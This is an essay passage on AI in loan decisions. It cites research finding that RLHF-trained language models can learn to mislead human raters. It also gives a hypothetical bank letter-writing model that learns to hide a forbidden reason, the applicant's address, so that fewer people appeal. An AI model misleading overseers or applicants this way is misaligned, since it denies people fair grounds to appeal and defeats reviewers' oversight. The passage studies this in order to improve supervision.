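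In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models can learn to mislead people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method that rewards the answers human raters prefer. Models could learn this without any intention to deceive. Raters don't penalize errors they can't see, so where they check badly, the easiest way to gain more approval may be to make wrong answers more convincing.

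Most credit-scoring models aren't trained on customers' reactions to refusals, so this danger doesn't apply to the score. It could easily apply to the letter explaining the refusal. For example, a bank might train a language model to write these letters and count every appeal as a failure. If 30% of recipients appeal when the letter mentions their address, but only 10% when it mentions their income, the training will favour letters about income, whether or not the refusal is justified. This would happen even though nobody at the bank decided to hide the postcode. Appeals would fall, and a manager might take that as a sign that the decisions had improved.

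More recent experiments with human judges have had mixed results. Recchia and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed some encouraging earlier work and found that participants had information the AI models lacked, which probably helped them catch errors. This makes the earlier results weaker evidence that people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. The finding is more encouraging for a loan applicant, who does have such information. The system may have data on 100,000 borrowers, but she knows whether she missed a payment. A paid reviewer in another city has neither the system's data nor her knowledge of her own payments.

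A recommendation made Benk and Miller's participants more willing to accept the AI's answer, so a bank could let reviewers study a file before they learn the system's decision. Reviewers would still have everything they need to judge the applicant's finances, but they would have to see the decision and its reasons afterwards to catch a forbidden reason. At 29 seconds a file, they are unlikely to have time for both steps.
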